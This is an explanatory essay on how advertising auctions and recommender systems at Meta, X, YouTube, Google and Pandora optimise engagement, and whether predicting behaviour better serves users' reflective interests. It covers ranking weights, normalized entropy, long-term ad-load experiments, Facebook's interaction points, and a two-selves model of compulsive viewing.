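# Engagement optimisation in advertising and recommender systems, and whether larger models serve their users

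## How ads and posts are chosen, and what "users' interests" can mean

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as posts, videos or advertisements, for each user of a website or app. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X all depend on such systems, and all sell advertising. Their engineers train machine-learning models on records of what users did, to predict whether a given user will click on a given item, like it, watch it to the end, or buy the product in it. Engagement is the usual name for this recorded behaviour (clicks, likes, comments, shares, time spent). Engagement optimisation means choosing items to get more of it.

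The models have grown very large. In an engineering post, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, says it trains GEM, its most advanced advertising model, at the scale of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Larger models can predict behaviour more accurately, but this may not make users better off, because a click or a purchase is a proxy, a measurable quantity that companies optimise in place of one that is hard to measure. Where the proxy and users' benefit could differ depends on what the models predict and what the platform does with the predictions.

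### From a thousand posts to one screen

A user who opens Facebook sees two or three posts and perhaps an ad. Facebook (2021) describes how its software chooses the posts. The software first retrieves every post it could show: all undeleted posts from the user's friends, groups and pages since the last login, older posts the user hasn't seen, and posts the user has seen but that friends have since started discussing. In 2021 it retrieved an average of more than 1,000 posts per user per day. A small model that needed little compute then cut these to about 500, so that the more compute-intensive neural networks had fewer posts to process.

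X, which was called Twitter until 2023, draws on a wider pool. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X released its current ranking code on 20 January 2026. Candidate posts come both from accounts the user follows and from the whole network, according to the description X (2026) updated in May. To search the whole network, the system uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and another to do the same for every post, then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

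The model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining candidate. X's engineers adapted their model from the language model Grok-1. For each post, it outputs 15 probabilities, including those of liking, replying, reposting, watching the video, lingering on the post and following its author, as well as blocking, muting and reporting. X says it has removed every feature that engineers had designed by hand, so the predictions depend mainly on the user's own record of engagement.

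Fifteen probabilities do not put a list in order, so the system has to turn them into one number. Both companies use a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

At X the weights on blocking, muting and reporting are negative. The size of the weights can decide which of two posts ranks higher. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports one set of weights from 2023 that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found in a readme file. A like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. If these figures are accurate, a holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like from a given user, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 0.2% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.054 = 0.114. A provocative opinion with chances of 2%, 0.5% and 2% would score 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.54 = 0.555. The opinion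 scores almost five times as high as the photo, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

Facebook chose its weights partly by surveying users. It asked which interactions they found meaningful and which posts were worth their time, and gave more weight to the actions associated with those answers. The survey answers affected the score only through the weights. By that account, the models still predicted actions such as likes, comments and shares.

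The system then sorts the posts by score and makes final adjustments for variety. X lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and Facebook avoids showing, for example, several videos in a row.

### The auction for the ad

Some places on the screen are for sale. At Meta an auction fills them, and it has to be quick: in a post of August 2026, Meta writes of retrieving and ranking thousands of ads within milliseconds. The entrants are the ads whose advertisers chose an audience that includes this user. The winner, as Instagram explains to its users, is the ad with the highest "total value score", which has three ingredients. One is the advertiser's bid. Another is the estimated action rate, the probability that the user will do what the advertiser is after, such as visiting its website or installing its app. The third is a quality score, which reflects how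 often people hide the ad and whether it has defects such as sensational language. Instagram gives no formula. Power Digital, a marketing agency, writes it as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

Meta's version may differ in detail, but multiplying an advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of a response is standard. According to *Representation Learning-Assisted Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2019), ad ranking generally depends on the predicted click-through rate (the share of showings that lead to a click) times the bid. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* likewise lists bids, campaign goals and a quality score. If an advertiser offers 15 dollars for a purchase and one showing in 500 leads to a purchase, a showing is worth 3 cents to that advertiser on average.

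Here is an invented auction between three ads, with all amounts in dollars per 1,000 showings except the bid.

| Ad | Bid per action | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristwatch | 40 (purchase) | 0.05% | 20 | −2 | 18 |
| Running shoes | 15 (purchase) | 0.2% | 30 | +2 | 32 |
| Mobile game | 4 (installation) | 0.9% | 36 | −6 | 30 |

The shoe ad wins. The watchmaker bids by far the most but comes last, because this user will almost certainly not buy a watch. The game ad has the highest expected value to its advertiser but loses because many people hide it.

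Now suppose that a larger model, with a longer record of this user's behaviour, detects that he has been reading about watches for weeks and estimates the chance of a watch purchase at 0.1%. The watch's total becomes 40 − 2 = 38 and the watch wins, although no bid has changed. The platform's estimate of the user decided the auction, which is why click prediction is "central to most online advertising systems", in the words of *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014).

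Facebook's developer tools have separate settings for what an advertiser wants and what it pays for, so the two can differ. Under the scheme in Facebook's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads*, the advertiser states how much an outcome is worth to it, Meta bids automatically on its behalf, and the advertiser pays for each impression (each showing of the ad). Under the alternative, cost per action, the advertiser pays for each conversion, which is the action it wants people to take, such as a purchase or an installation. Under both schemes, Meta uses predictions to steer the ad towards the people most likely to convert.

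### What the log holds, and how engineers grade a prediction

What the user does with the screen becomes training data. In *Memento* (2026), a paper on Meta's ad models, each row of data contains a user, an ad and a label. For the click task, the label is 1 if the user clicked on the ad, and for the conversion task it is 1 if a click led to a conversion. The action rate of the running shoes above could thus be a predicted 2% chance of a click multiplied by a predicted 10% chance of a purchase after the click. The researchers trained the models on about 50 billion examples and tested them on the next billion or so, which recorded what users did afterwards.

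Meta continuously trains GEM on new data from both ads and ordinary posts, but the log is still a narrow record. Clicks and conversions are rare, so most rows carry little information. The log also has no rows for ads the user never saw, so each new model learns from the selections of the one before it. Each row records the user, the ad and a label, but not whether the buyer was glad of the purchase.

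The standard grade for such a model is normalized entropy (NE): the model's prediction error divided by the error of always guessing the average rate. Lower is better. For a single impression the error is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model put the chance of a click at 1% and the user clicked, the error is −ln(0.01) = 4.605 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the user did not click, it is −ln(0.99), about 0.01. Averaged over N impressions, with yᵢ = 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, pᵢ the prediction and p the average click rate, this gives

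NE = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] ÷ −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

At a click rate of 1%, the denominator is 0.01 × 4.605 + 0.99 × 0.01005, or about 0.056 nats. A model with an average error of 0.0448 nats has an NE of 0.0448 / 0.056 = 0.80. A perfect model would score 0, and a model that only matches the constant guess scores 1.

An example shows how much sorting an NE near 0.80 takes. Suppose a model finds one impression in 20 where the true chance of a click is 12%, and the chance for all the others is about 0.42%. The average is still 1%, but the small group accounts for 60% of all clicks, the error falls to 0.0442 and the NE is 0.79. Even in that group, 88 people in 100 do not click. Gains in NE are typically small. *CAViaR* (2023), a paper on video recommendation, applies NE to three models that predict engagement, and reports improvements of 0.85% to 1.4% from adding information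 about context.

NE also penalises a model that ranks impressions correctly but gives probabilities that are too high or too low. AUC, another common measure, depends only on the ranking, which is why Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) prefer NE for Meta's ad models in *Kunlun*. Doubling all the probabilities of the model just described leaves its ranking unchanged but raises its NE from 0.79 to 0.85. The same error can change the winner of an auction. If all three action rates in the table are doubled, the totals become 38 for the watch, 62 for the shoes and 66 for the game, so the game wins when the shoes should have.

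### Two targets, one revenue

Posts and ads appear on the same screen, but the models that choose them have had different targets. The feed ranks posts for engagement, which creates more ad slots because a user who stays for 40 minutes scrolls past more of them than one who leaves after ten. The ad model predicts clicks and conversions, and better predictions raise the price of those slots. For a shoe seller who values a purchase at 15 dollars, 1,000 showings of an ad are worth 30 dollars if 0.2% lead to a purchase, and 45 dollars if a better model finds people who buy at a rate of 0.3%.

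Meta (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, ad impressions rose 14% from a year earlier and the average price per ad rose 12%. Together these give an increase of 27.7% (1.14 × 1.12 = 1.277), close to the 28% growth in total revenue, which reached $60.80 billion. These figures don't show how much of either increase came from better models. Daily users rose by only 3%, so each saw roughly a tenth more ads, but that could come from longer visits or more ads per minute, and prices also move with advertisers' budgets.

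The separation between ranking posts and ranking ads may not last. Meta expects its work on GEM to lead to one engagement model that ranks both. X currently has a separate module that places ads among the posts.

The models predict the behaviour of users, who pay no money for the feed. Yan Lau, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in *A Brief Primer on the Economics of Targeted Advertising* (2020) that users instead give their time, attention and personal data. What they get in return depends on what one counts as being in their interest.

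### Four meanings of a user's interest

Suppose a man opens a video app in bed at eleven, intending to watch for a while, and is still watching at one. When an ad for running shoes comes up, he taps it and buys a pair for 90 dollars.

Judged by his choices, the evening was a success. He chose to watch every video, and he bought the shoes with his own money. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what a person's actions suggest they want. There are good reasons to use this standard. He knows his own tastes and circumstances better than any platform or regulator, and a choice that takes his time or money is harder to fake than an answer to a questionnaire. Platforms also have billions of rows of data on what people choose.

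But if somebody had asked him at dinner, he would have said he wanted half an hour of videos, then sleep, and no more spending until payday. This is what he would choose on reflection. The nearest evidence of it is his stated preference, what he says he wants when asked, but the two are not the same, because people's answers change with the question. In research on privacy that Lau reviews, people value their data differently depending on whether they are asked to pay to protect it or to accept money for giving it up, and what they say about privacy often does not match what they do. So when statements and behaviour conflict, we cannot assume that the statement is truer. Researchers use formal models of inconsistent preferences to try to work out when it is.

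His satisfaction afterwards is different again. The next morning he says in a survey that the videos were very funny and worth his time, and that he is annoyed with himself about the shoes. Facebook's survey questions are meant to capture this sort of judgement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking (2024)* summarises discussions among participants from seven large platforms, who saw much unrealised potential in signals other than engagement, but also technical barriers, including the quantity and quality of the data. Satisfaction can also mislead, because a buyer may be content with a bad deal if he never saw the better one.

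Interests can also mean how things turn out for the user. He overslept and lost a day's pay, but the shoes were right for his bad knee, no other shop sold them for less, and he ran in them for two years.

| Meaning of his interest | Two hours of video | The shoes |
|---|---|---|
| What he chose | Good | Good |
| What he would choose on reflection | Bad | Bad |
| How satisfied he was the next morning | Good | Bad |
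| How it turned out | Bad | Good |

No two rows agree. The example is designed to make them differ, and on many evenings all four would agree. But because they can differ, "the user got what he wanted" can be true of a session by one row and false by another, and a study that measures one row has not measured the others.

For purchases, the last row has the best-developed theory. It concerns decision quality, which is how good a choice is for the chooser compared with the alternatives open to him, including price, quality and later regret. Lau explains that targeting could help consumers spend less time searching and end up with a product closer to what they were looking for. In some economic models, sellers also compete harder on price, because buyers expect further searching to turn up good offers. In other models, a seller with market power can use personal data to identify the people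 who care least about price and show them an inflated one, or competing sellers can each concentrate on their own small group of customers and charge more. A buyer could then get an excellent match and still pay too much for it, which records of clicks and conversions would not show.

User welfare, meaning how well off the user is as a result, could refer to any of the last three rows, and some economists would say the first. Researchers measure it with methods as different as surveys, prices and how much money people would accept to give up a service.

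NE measures only how well a model predicts the first row. Suppose Meta trains a larger model on a longer history of the man with the shoes. The model might show him the shoes because he has been reading about knee pain, or it might show him the ad at one in the morning because he tends to buy things after midnight. In both cases it gave a higher probability to a purchase he then made, and the same rise in probability lowers NE by the same amount. Meta's August 2026 post on its newer ad models reports their accuracy in NE and their effect in conversions and ad clicks, and those figures would also be the same in both cases. Which of the four improves when a larger model predicts behaviour better?

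## 2002 to 2018: clicks, then watch time, then interactions as the target

Clicks were the first target because advertisers paid for them. YouTube replaced them with watch time in 2012, and in 2018 Facebook began ranking its feed using a score that gave points for comments, reactions and reshares. Both companies changed targets after finding a fault in the old one, but the new targets also had faults.

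### Paying by the click

Websites first sold advertising the way magazines do, at a price per thousand showings. An advertiser paid the same however many people clicked, so in the short run a site lost no revenue by showing ads that interested nobody. In the late 1990s the search engine GoTo began to charge by the click, and Google followed in February 2002 with AdWords Select. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz describe this history in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (2007). GoTo ranked ads by bid, while Google also considered how often people clicked on each ad.

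Suppose a law firm bids 5 dollars per click on searches for "knee brace" and a shop bids 1 dollar. Of every 1,000 people who see the ads, 2 click on the law firm's and 30 on the shop's. If both paid their full bids (the auction usually charges the winner less), the top position would earn 10 dollars per thousand searches from the law firm and 30 from the shop. Ranking by bid alone would therefore put the ad that earns less on top. A bad prediction can do the same. If the search engine predicts 8 clicks per thousand for the law firm's ad, it will value the ad at 40 dollars, put it on top and collect 10. Under pay-per-click the search engine bears that loss of 20 dollars per thousand searches, whereas under the old fixed price the advertiser would have borne the cost of showing an ad to people who ignored it. A company that handles billions of searches therefore has good reason to hire people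 who can predict clicks.

### Two click models

For an ad that has run for months, counting past clicks gives a decent estimate. New ads and rare searches have no such record, so the search engine needs a model that can generalise from other ads. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe the one Google used for search ads. It was a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in statistics, at enormous size. Each feature of a showing, such as a word in the query or in the ad, has a coefficient. The model adds up the coefficients of the features that are present and turns the sum s into a probability:

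p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If three features are present, with coefficients of −4.0 (a baseline), +0.6 (the query and the ad share a word) and +0.3 (this particular ad), the sum is −3.1 and the predicted chance of a click is 4.3%. Once the user has clicked or not, the model adjusts each of the three coefficients by a small step in proportion to its error. With a step size of 0.1, a click would raise the next prediction for the same three features to 5.7%, and no click would lower it to just under 4.3%. A click changes the prediction much more because the model gave it a low probability, so the error is larger.

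Google's model had billions of coefficients but used only a few hundred for a typical showing of an ad. Much of the paper is about saving memory. In some of the models, half of all distinct features occurred only once in billions of training examples, and storing a coefficient for a word that never recurs wastes memory. The engineers used a training method that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. A simpler rule that ignored each feature until it had appeared a set number of times needed more than three times as many non-zero coefficients to reach the same accuracy. The engineers also gave each coefficient its own step size, so that coefficients for common words, on which the model already had plenty of evidence, changed less than those for rare words. This cut AucLoss by 11.2%, and McMahan and colleagues considered a 1% reduction large.

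AucLoss is 1 minus AUC, the measure of ranking. The team also scored its models on squared error and on the logarithmic error that forms the numerator of normalized entropy. To test the models on unseen data with little extra computation, they had the models predict each new batch of traffic before training on it. They broke down the results by country and search topic because a small average gain could hide a loss in some group. They also added a layer to correct predictions that were systematically too high or too low. They could not theoretically guarantee that this correction would work, because the model's predictions determine which ads people see, and therefore which data it gets next.

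Facebook had a harder problem, since people scrolling through a feed have not typed a query. By 2014 it had over 750 million daily users and more than a million advertisers, according to *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook*, by Xinran He and colleagues. In their model, a collection of decision trees first sorted each showing of an ad by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user had clicked on this advertiser's ads before and, if so, whether it was in the past week. The leaf where the showing ended up in each tree then served as a feature in a logistic regression. A tree can capture combinations that a plain sum of coefficients misses, such as an ad that works only on young people in the evening. The combined model beat trees alone and logistic regression alone by over 3% in normalized entropy. The paper also tracked calibration, the ratio of predicted clicks to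 actual ones. The choice of features mattered most, and the best ones recorded the user's past behaviour or the ad's past performance.

Both teams scored their models only on how well they predicted clicks. In the talk that accompanied the Google paper, McMahan and colleagues argued that search ads align incentives, because the search engine earns money only if the user clicks. Pay-per-click did make irrelevant ads unprofitable, but it aligns incentives less well when an ad is misleading. If an ad promised a free brace and led to a page selling a course of injections, Google would earn the same from that click as from one that led to a good brace, and the model would learn from both to predict more clicks on similar ads.

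### Ads blindness

A user who clicks on a bad ad may click on fewer ads later. Google's search ads group called this "ads blindness" and used "ads sightedness" for the opposite, a growing willingness to look at ads. If blindness is real, the record of a click leaves out the later clicks lost because of it. Blindness is also hard to measure. In an ordinary A/B test, the company shows one random group of users more ads and compares its clicks with those of everyone else. Clicks go up at once because there are more ads to click on. Any learned aversion is much smaller and builds up over months. Over that time, seasonal changes and other software updates shift the direct effect by more than the aversion itself.

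Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe their solution to this problem in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. After the test, they ran a "post-period" in which both groups got exactly the same ads. Suppose one group has seen twice the usual number of ads for three months, and both groups now see the usual number. If the first group clicks on 2.9 ads in every 100 and the second on 3.0, the gap must come from a change in the users, because both groups are now seeing the same ads. The first group's willingness to click has fallen by 3.3%.

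A post-period produces a result only after months of waiting. The team therefore added another group, drawn afresh each day from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the normal ad load, and showed it the heavy load too. (Strictly, the team drew cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a browser.) On any given day both groups see the same heavy load, but the original group has seen it for weeks and the new one only since that morning, so the difference between them measures what users have learned over those weeks.

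Google ran such studies on ten changes to the number of ads and the way it ranked them. In each case, people's average willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, along a curve of roughly the same shape. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had been seeing. The full paper, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang's *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), measures quality by how relevant the ad was and how good its landing page was. The team used these studies to build a model that predicts the eventual change from early measurements. The model was built from few data points because each took about three months to collect, and the team found the effects of changes to the look of the page much harder to predict.

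Showing fewer ads can increase revenue. In an example with invented numbers, a search engine removes its worst ads, which had brought in 2% of its clicks. As users learn that the remaining ads are worth a look, their willingness to click gradually rises towards a level 3% higher, with about 63% of the increase coming in the first 60 days.

| Time since the cut | Willingness to click | Total clicks |
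|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | about +0% | −2.0% |
| Day 14 | +0.6% | −1.4% |
| Day 90 | +2.3% | +0.3% |
| Eventually | +3.0% | +0.9% |

A manager who reads the result after two weeks will cancel the change. One who waits three months will keep it.

Google acted on the findings in 2011 by changing the formula that ranks search ads to include the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to how satisfied users were after clicking. Over two years it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. The cut improved the experience for users. It reduced revenue in the short term but eventually helped the business, according to Hohnhold and colleagues, who call the idea that more ads mean more money "misguided when taking the long view".

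They worked for Google, and their post gives no revenue figures. They acknowledge that experiments that assign users at random cannot measure how advertisers react. If half the slots disappear for everyone, advertisers may bid more for those that remain, and part of the gain could come from those higher bids. Still, the new target was an improvement because it counted the future clicks lost because of an ad against that ad, so the misleading offer of a free brace became less attractive to Google as well as to the user. But it still measured willingness to click, so somebody who clicked on more ads and later regretted more purchases would count as a success.

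### When listeners cannot look away

Ads in a radio stream take up the listener's time, whereas a person can ignore ads on a search page. Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran a much larger experiment on ad load than most companies have published. The latest account is *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which follows a 2018 version by Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov. Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups and kept them there for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. The experiment ran from June 2014 to April 2016, according to its entry in a public register of trials (Reiley, 2018, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising*). The 2024 paper notes that the researchers agreed with Pandora's management to present their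 results without discussing the implications for company policy.

Playing more ads per hour reduced listening time on Pandora almost linearly. It made little difference whether Pandora interrupted the music more often or played more ads in each break. The effect after 21 months was three times as large as it would have been in a month-long experiment.

That factor of three greatly affects the choice of how many ads to run. Suppose listening falls in a straight line as ads increase, h = H(1 − b × a), where a is the number of ads per hour, H is the listening there would be with no ads, and b is the share of H lost to each ad. If every ad brings in the same amount, revenue is proportional to a × h and peaks at a = 1/(2b). A manager who relies on the one-month figure uses a third of the true b, and so sets the ad load at three times the level that maximises revenue. The straight line may not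 hold so far outside the range that Pandora tested, but the error still leads to too many ads for listeners.

Pandora also sold subscriptions without ads, and more ads caused more people to buy them. *Older listeners are as likely to pay to avoid ads* (Price, 2018), a summary for publishers, reports that the main difference between age groups was that older listeners were as likely to pay as to leave. Some irritation can therefore be profitable for a company. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment that varied the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. Subscriptions settled at their new level within six months, but listening took more than a year, so a six-month experiment would have measured all of the gain in subscriptions and only part of the loss in listening.

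The results for social media look different. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used a design much like Google's to vary how densely ads appeared in LinkedIn's feed while holding ad quality constant. In the first three months, the learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, hid 82% of the ads that users would have seen, and time on the platform rose by only 6%.

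That is a bad trade for a platform. With 18% of the former ad load and 6% more time, it would show about 19% as many ads as before (0.18 × 1.06 = 0.19). Even if the long-run response were three times as large, as at Pandora, the figure would be only 21%, and the price of an ad would have to rise almost fivefold to make up for it. So Google's case for fewer ads doesn't carry over to a feed, where people can scroll past an ad in half a second and few seem to leave because of it. They may stay because the ads do them little harm or because they have nowhere better to go, and time on the platform doesn't show which.

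### YouTube counts minutes

Clicks had a similar weakness as a basis for recommending videos. Uploaders choose the title and thumbnail, and can use them to promise things the video does not contain. A model trained on clicks will recommend the videos with the most enticing titles and thumbnails, even if the videos don't match them. In March 2012 YouTube changed its recommendations to favour videos that people went on to watch. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering there, recalled in a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, that views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss because it thought the remaining views were worth more to viewers. It also set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and reached it that October.

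*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system of two neural networks. The first picked a few hundred candidates from the whole collection of videos, and the second ranked them. The ranking network predicted how many minutes a user would watch each video if YouTube showed it to him, counting zero if he did not click. The engineers built it by making one small change to a click model.

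An ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, which are the number of showings that got a click divided by the number that did not. If 40 showings in 1,000 led to a click, the odds are 40/960. The engineers instead gave each clicked example a weight equal to the time the user then watched, and each unclicked example a weight of 1. In training, a clicked video that someone watched for six minutes now counts as much as six clicks. To see what the model learns, take a single video and let W be the total weight of its clicked showings and U the number of unclicked ones. Training looks for the value q that maximises

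W ln q + U ln(1 − q)

The maximum is at q = W/(W + U), where the odds, q/(1 − q), equal W/U, the total watch time divided by the number of showings without a click. When clicks are rare, U is close to the total number of showings, so the odds are close to the average watch time per showing. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* shows that the odds overestimate this average by a factor of about 1 + P, where P is the chance of a click.

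With three invented videos, each shown 1,000 times, the numbers look like this:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Learned odds | True minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50/900 = 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Bicycle repair | 40 | 6 | 240 | 240/960 = 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Three-hour talk show | 15 | 40 | 600 | 600/985 = 0.609 | 0.600 |

A click model ranks the video with the misleading thumbnail first and the talk show last. The weighted model reverses that order. Its error is largest for the video with the misleading thumbnail, which is clicked most often, but the error is far too small to change the ranking.

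The engineers also used watch time to evaluate the network. They took pairs of videos that a user had seen on the same page, one clicked and one not, and checked which the model scored higher. If the unclicked video scored higher, they counted the time spent watching the clicked one as mispredicted. The largest network they tested, with three hidden layers, mispredicted 34.6% of watch time, compared with 41.6% for a model with no hidden layers.

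Watch time fixed the fault it was meant to fix, because a video that disappoints everyone within thirty seconds cannot score well on it. But it introduced a bias towards long videos. In the table, the talk show wins mostly because it is long, yet someone with a broken chain needs six minutes of bicycle repair and would gain nothing from forty. The measure also treats all minutes alike. The man in bed who meant to watch for half an hour and watched for two hours counts four times as much as if he had stopped when he meant to, whether he was enjoying himself or just failing to stop. Goodrow writes that YouTube realised people do not value everything they watch, and began surveying them about it.

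*RankMixer* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests a ranking model for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, on how well it predicts whether users finish a video or soon skip to the next one. This target removes the advantage that watch time gives to three-hour talk shows, but it probably favours ten-second videos, which are easy to finish. ByteDance, which owns both apps, launched the model for all Douyin users and measured the result in active days, which rose by 0.3%, and time spent in the app, which rose by 1.08%.

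### Facebook's points for interaction

On 11 January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and media. He said research showed that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for our well-being, but that passively reading articles or watching videos may not be, even if they are entertaining or informative. The new goal was "meaningful social interactions", which employees shortened to MSI. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but said the time they did spend would be more valuable. Three weeks later the company reported that earlier changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day.

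Facebook also had a commercial motive, according to articles the *Wall Street Journal* published in September 2021. The articles were based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. They reported that comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017 even as people watched more video, and that staff feared users who had stopped talking to each other would eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives are compatible, because a feed full of friends' conversations could be good for users and also keep them on Facebook.

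The *Journal* reported the points that the company gave to each interaction in the 2018 scheme:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or event reply | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on how the two people were connected, so an interaction between friends counted for more than one between strangers. A comment earned 30 points whether it was friendly or hostile, so a post that started an argument could outrank one that people would merely like, as with Twitter's 2023 weights. For example, before those multipliers, a 10% chance that a user would comment on a neighbour's post about immigrants was worth 3 points, while a 30% chance that she would like a cousin's baby photo was worth 0.3.

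Facebook's own researchers came to a similar conclusion. Data scientists wrote in one memo quoted by the *Journal* that the approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". Others found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Publishers and political parties adapted to what worked. A 2019 report by company researchers described complaints from parties in several European countries. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

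Facebook disputed the *Journal*'s account. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the newspaper that people will find some ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit them. A spokeswoman said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and cited research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, accused the newspaper of deliberate mischaracterisation.

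The point about decades of division addresses a broader charge than the memos made. The data scientists had written about which posts gained from the new score, and they had the company's own data on that. The evidence from Poland is weaker because it is one team's estimate of its own posts, with no comparison to what the party would have posted under the old ranking. Polish politics was also becoming more bitter for other reasons.

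Facebook's ranking score counted the interactions a post would set off after the user shared it, which favoured material that spread through long chains of strangers. In 2020 the company removed that part of the score for posts on politics and health. When staff proposed doing the same for other subjects, Zuckerberg was reluctant, and an internal summary of the meeting said the company would not go ahead if there was a material trade-off with MSI (meaningful social interactions). MSI had begun as a stand-in for users' well-being, but by then Facebook was using it to judge changes meant to protect that well-being.

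The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021, from the same documents, that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. By 2019, the newspaper reported, Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts which drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

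## 2016 to 2025: the argument that behaviour misstates what people want

Watch time, interaction points and finished videos are all records of what users did. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) argued that a company cannot learn what its users want from such records. Ekstrand and Willemsen, both computer scientists, were criticising their own field, where engineers increasingly trained recommender systems on clicks instead of ratings, judged the systems by how active users were, and ignored what users said when it conflicted with what they did. As an example, they cited Neil Hunt of Netflix, who had said at a conference in 2014 that the company's key measure, whether people watched films, could not distinguish between viewers who got value from the service and viewers who were addicted to it.

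Ekstrand and Willemsen saw two possibilities when a user says one thing and does another. He may not know what he likes, in which case the system should follow his behaviour. Or he may want to change his behaviour, in which case recommendations based on it will reinforce the habit he wants to break. Someone who says he wants fewer angry political posts but keeps reading them could be in either position, and the log of his reading would be the same in both cases.

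The complaint also reached the general public in 2016. Tim Wu, a law professor, published *The Attention Merchants*, a history of businesses that gather people's attention and resell it to advertisers, from the penny newspapers of the 1830s to social media. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, argued in his essay *How Technology Is Hijacking Your Mind* that apps exploit psychological weaknesses, and compared refreshing a feed to pulling a slot machine's lever. Both mainly criticised companies that profit from distraction. The academic argument is more general because it also applies to a company that only wants to make its users happy.

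It can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Platforms judge what users want by what they do.
2. People often do things in the moment that they would not choose on reflection.
3. When the two conflict, what a person would choose on reflection is the better guide to his interests.
4. Platforms pick from an enormous stock of items, some of which people find hard to stop consuming and get little from.

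Conclusion: a platform can raise engagement and leave its users worse off, even if it is trying to help them.

The first premise is mostly true of YouTube and Facebook, although they also survey their users. There is plenty of evidence for the second, and *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) cites studies of smoking, savings and missed appointments. The third is a value judgement that no experiment can settle. The fourth is an empirical claim, and the argument's practical importance depends on how many items it is true of.

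### Two selves and a stream of videos

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turned the argument into a mathematical model. The paper compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may take this as a request for more and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach.

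In the model, a user watches items one after another. His reflective side gets value v from an item on average and gives up W, the value of whatever he would otherwise be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that he still has a use for more. Once he doesn't, further items are worth nothing to him, but he still gives up W for each one he watches. With probability p, an item triggers his impulsive side, which reacts faster, and he goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, he can decide to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

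A session therefore has two parts. The user first watches an average of 1/(1 − q) items that he wants to watch, and gains v − W from each. He then watches p/(1 − p) more, on average, before he manages to stop, and loses W on each. The expected number of items watched, T, and the expected value of the session to his reflective side, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

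His reflective side also decides whether to open the app, taking his impulsiveness into account. If S would be negative, he stays away, and T and S are both zero.

Suppose each video is worth 3 to a user, his time is worth 1 per video, and he initially wants ten videos (q = 0.9).

| Content | p | Videos he wants | Videos he watches | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
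| More interesting | 0 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 10 | 19 | 11 |
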